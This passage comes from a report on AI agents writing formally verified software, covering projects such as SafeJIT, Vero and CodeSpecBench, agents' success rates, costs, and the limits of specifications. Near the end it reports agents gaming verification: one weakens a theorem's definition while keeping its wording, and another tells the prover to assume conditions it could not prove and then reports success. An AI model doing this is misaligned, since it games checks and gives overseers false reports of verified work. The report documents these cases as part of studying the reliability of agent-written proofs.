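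The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then write far more data than the reserved space can hold. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

SafeJIT, a small JavaScript engine, appears to have the largest documented proof of any agent-written program. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, all written by agents in four weeks. The engine translates frequently used parts of a JavaScript program into machine code while the program runs. Attackers often exploit faults in this step, because a wrong assumption about a value's type can corrupt memory.

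The theorem states that the finished executable never crashes, whatever JavaScript program it receives. It covers the machine code itself, so a bug in the C compiler can't invalidate it. It doesn't establish that the engine runs JavaScript correctly, since an engine that quit immediately would also satisfy it. To check correctness, the developers compared the engine's output on 11 test programs with that of Node.js, an established JavaScript runtime. ProgramBench also uses this method, called differential testing.

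The proof still relies on Lean's kernel and on models of the processor and of Linux. An early model left out the instruction cache, which holds recently fetched code. The proof therefore succeeded even though a real processor might have run old instructions after the engine had written new ones. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found this one and another within minutes. After the agents corrected the models, the proofs failed and the engine needed repairs.

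Ebner wrote about 180 prompts and none of the proofs. Sixty-eight of the prompts were variations on "Excellent work, please continue!", but others required expertise. On the fifth day, for example, Ebner noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic, a standard method for reasoning about memory, and about 28,000 lines of proof had to be converted to it.

Other projects are larger by lines of program code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for automatic proof. Agents wrote almost all of it. For most of this software, the proofs rule out only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. The developers of F*, another proof language, report in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* that agents wrote a memory manager for the OCaml language and an implementation of TLS 1.3, the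 protocol behind secure web connections. Each has over 100,000 lines, including proofs.

### Whole repositories with code and proof

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents succeed across 43 repositories in Lean, based on existing projects in Python and several verification languages. The agent receives the data types, function signatures and formal specifications (2,705 across all the repositories). It must write the functions and prove every specification within 90 minutes. As on Zero2Repo, a repository with even one missing proof doesn't count as solved.

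GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of the four configurations, solving 27 of the 43 repositories and proving 87.3% of the specifications. Claude Opus 4.8 came second, solving 8 repositories. GPT-5.5's failures clustered in difficult repositories, where many specifications depended on a few general facts that the agent never found.

Agents could sometimes make the proofs easier by changing the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithm. A user who needs fast code would have to say so in the specification.

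Agents do better when the code already exists. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 completed all 100 proofs drawn from 11 repositories. Under a stricter rule about which unproved assumptions a proof may use, the best total was 96.

### From written intent to a formal specification

Vero supplies the specifications, and people reviewed each one. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, which exposed several errors. But a specification can be possible to meet and still be wrong, like the one for sorting. No proof can rule this out, because the user's intention isn't written in a formal language, so a checker can't compare it with the specification.

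Philipp reports that an agent writing software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The code passed every proof because no specification covered the order of the fields. Even the opening exchange with another program worked. The fault appeared only when OpenSSH, an independent implementation, couldn't read the first encrypted message.

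*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can write specifications from ordinary language. For each task, the model writes two Python functions, a precondition that checks whether the input is allowed and a postcondition that checks whether the result is right. A specification passes only if it accepts every valid example and rejects every invalid one. Because the specifications are executable, the benchmark can score them without proofs.

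GPT-5-mini did best at writing specifications for 2,347 self-contained problems, with 48.6% passing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with 20.2% passing. It solved 91.3% of the self-contained problems but wrote passing specifications for only 41.8% of them.

In one problem, the program must replace every period in an internet address with `[.]`, so that 1.1.1.1 becomes `1[.]1[.]1[.]1`. A model solved it correctly, but its postcondition also required that the result contain no periods, which rejects every correct answer.

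More often, specifications for the self-contained problems were too permissive. GPT-5-mini's specifications accepted every valid example in 81.9% of tasks but rejected every invalid one in only 61.6%. Some of these misses are minor. About 80% of the invalid inputs that Chen and colleagues analysed had the wrong type or format, or a number outside the allowed range. A specification could describe the result correctly and still fail because it allowed an input of 10,001 where the limit was 10,000.

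The repository score probably also understates the models' understanding. Many specifications failed because the model hadn't connected them properly to the existing code. When Chen and colleagues supplied that connection for 198 issues, GPT-5-mini's pass rate on them rose from 24.2% to 59.6%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *VeriBench*, from 2026, agents must choose which properties to prove and then prove them. Codex scored 0.42 out of 1 and Claude Code 0.36.

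Agents can also weaken a specification while working on the proof. Lwin describes how redefining "greatest element" as merely "element" leaves a theorem's wording unchanged but removes most of its meaning. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Evaluators can block known tricks automatically, but a person still has to read the specification.

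### What is practical now, and what resists

The case for verified software depends on how much labor and money it takes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the human effort at about 3 person-years for CompCert, a verified C compiler, and about 20 for the operating-system kernel seL4. Philipp supervised an agent for about six hours on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several models can prove strong properties of part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

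Verification sometimes takes much more effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), agents proved properties of xv6, a small, human-written operating-system kernel. This took 102 days and 6,058 human prompts, more than 30 times as many prompts as for SafeJIT.

The successes also come from similar kinds of software. Compression, encryption and language engines have stable, precise definitions, often in published standards. Philipp's agents also built a messaging program with a graphical interface, but no proof could show that it looked acceptable or ran smoothly. The proofs also didn't cover the code that sends data over the network. Ganguly and colleagues leave out programs that keep data between calls, and Vero has no programs whose parts run at the same time.

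Programs that use outside services are difficult to verify because the proof must assume how those services behave. If an online shop's proof assumes that the payment company confirms each payment exactly once, a duplicate confirmation could make the shop send two parcels, even though the proof is still valid. Ebner handled a similar problem by assuming that almost any request to Linux might fail, so the engine had to handle every failure. That works for the twelve kinds of request SafeJIT makes, but a web service can change its behaviour without notice.

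Requirements also change, and ImperialViolet warns that a change to one precisely specified part can spread to everything built on it. Agents can do much of the repair, as they did each time SafeJIT gained a feature, but SafeJIT's central requirement, that it never crash, stayed the same. When a customer changes what the software should do, someone must revise the formal specification and check again that it matches what the customer wants.

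The expense tracker has both sorts of requirement. A formal version of `total` takes a few lines, and an agent could probably prove it in minutes. Requirement 5, that a spreadsheet program can open the exported file, would need a formal description of what spreadsheet programs accept, so it is easier to check by opening the file in one.
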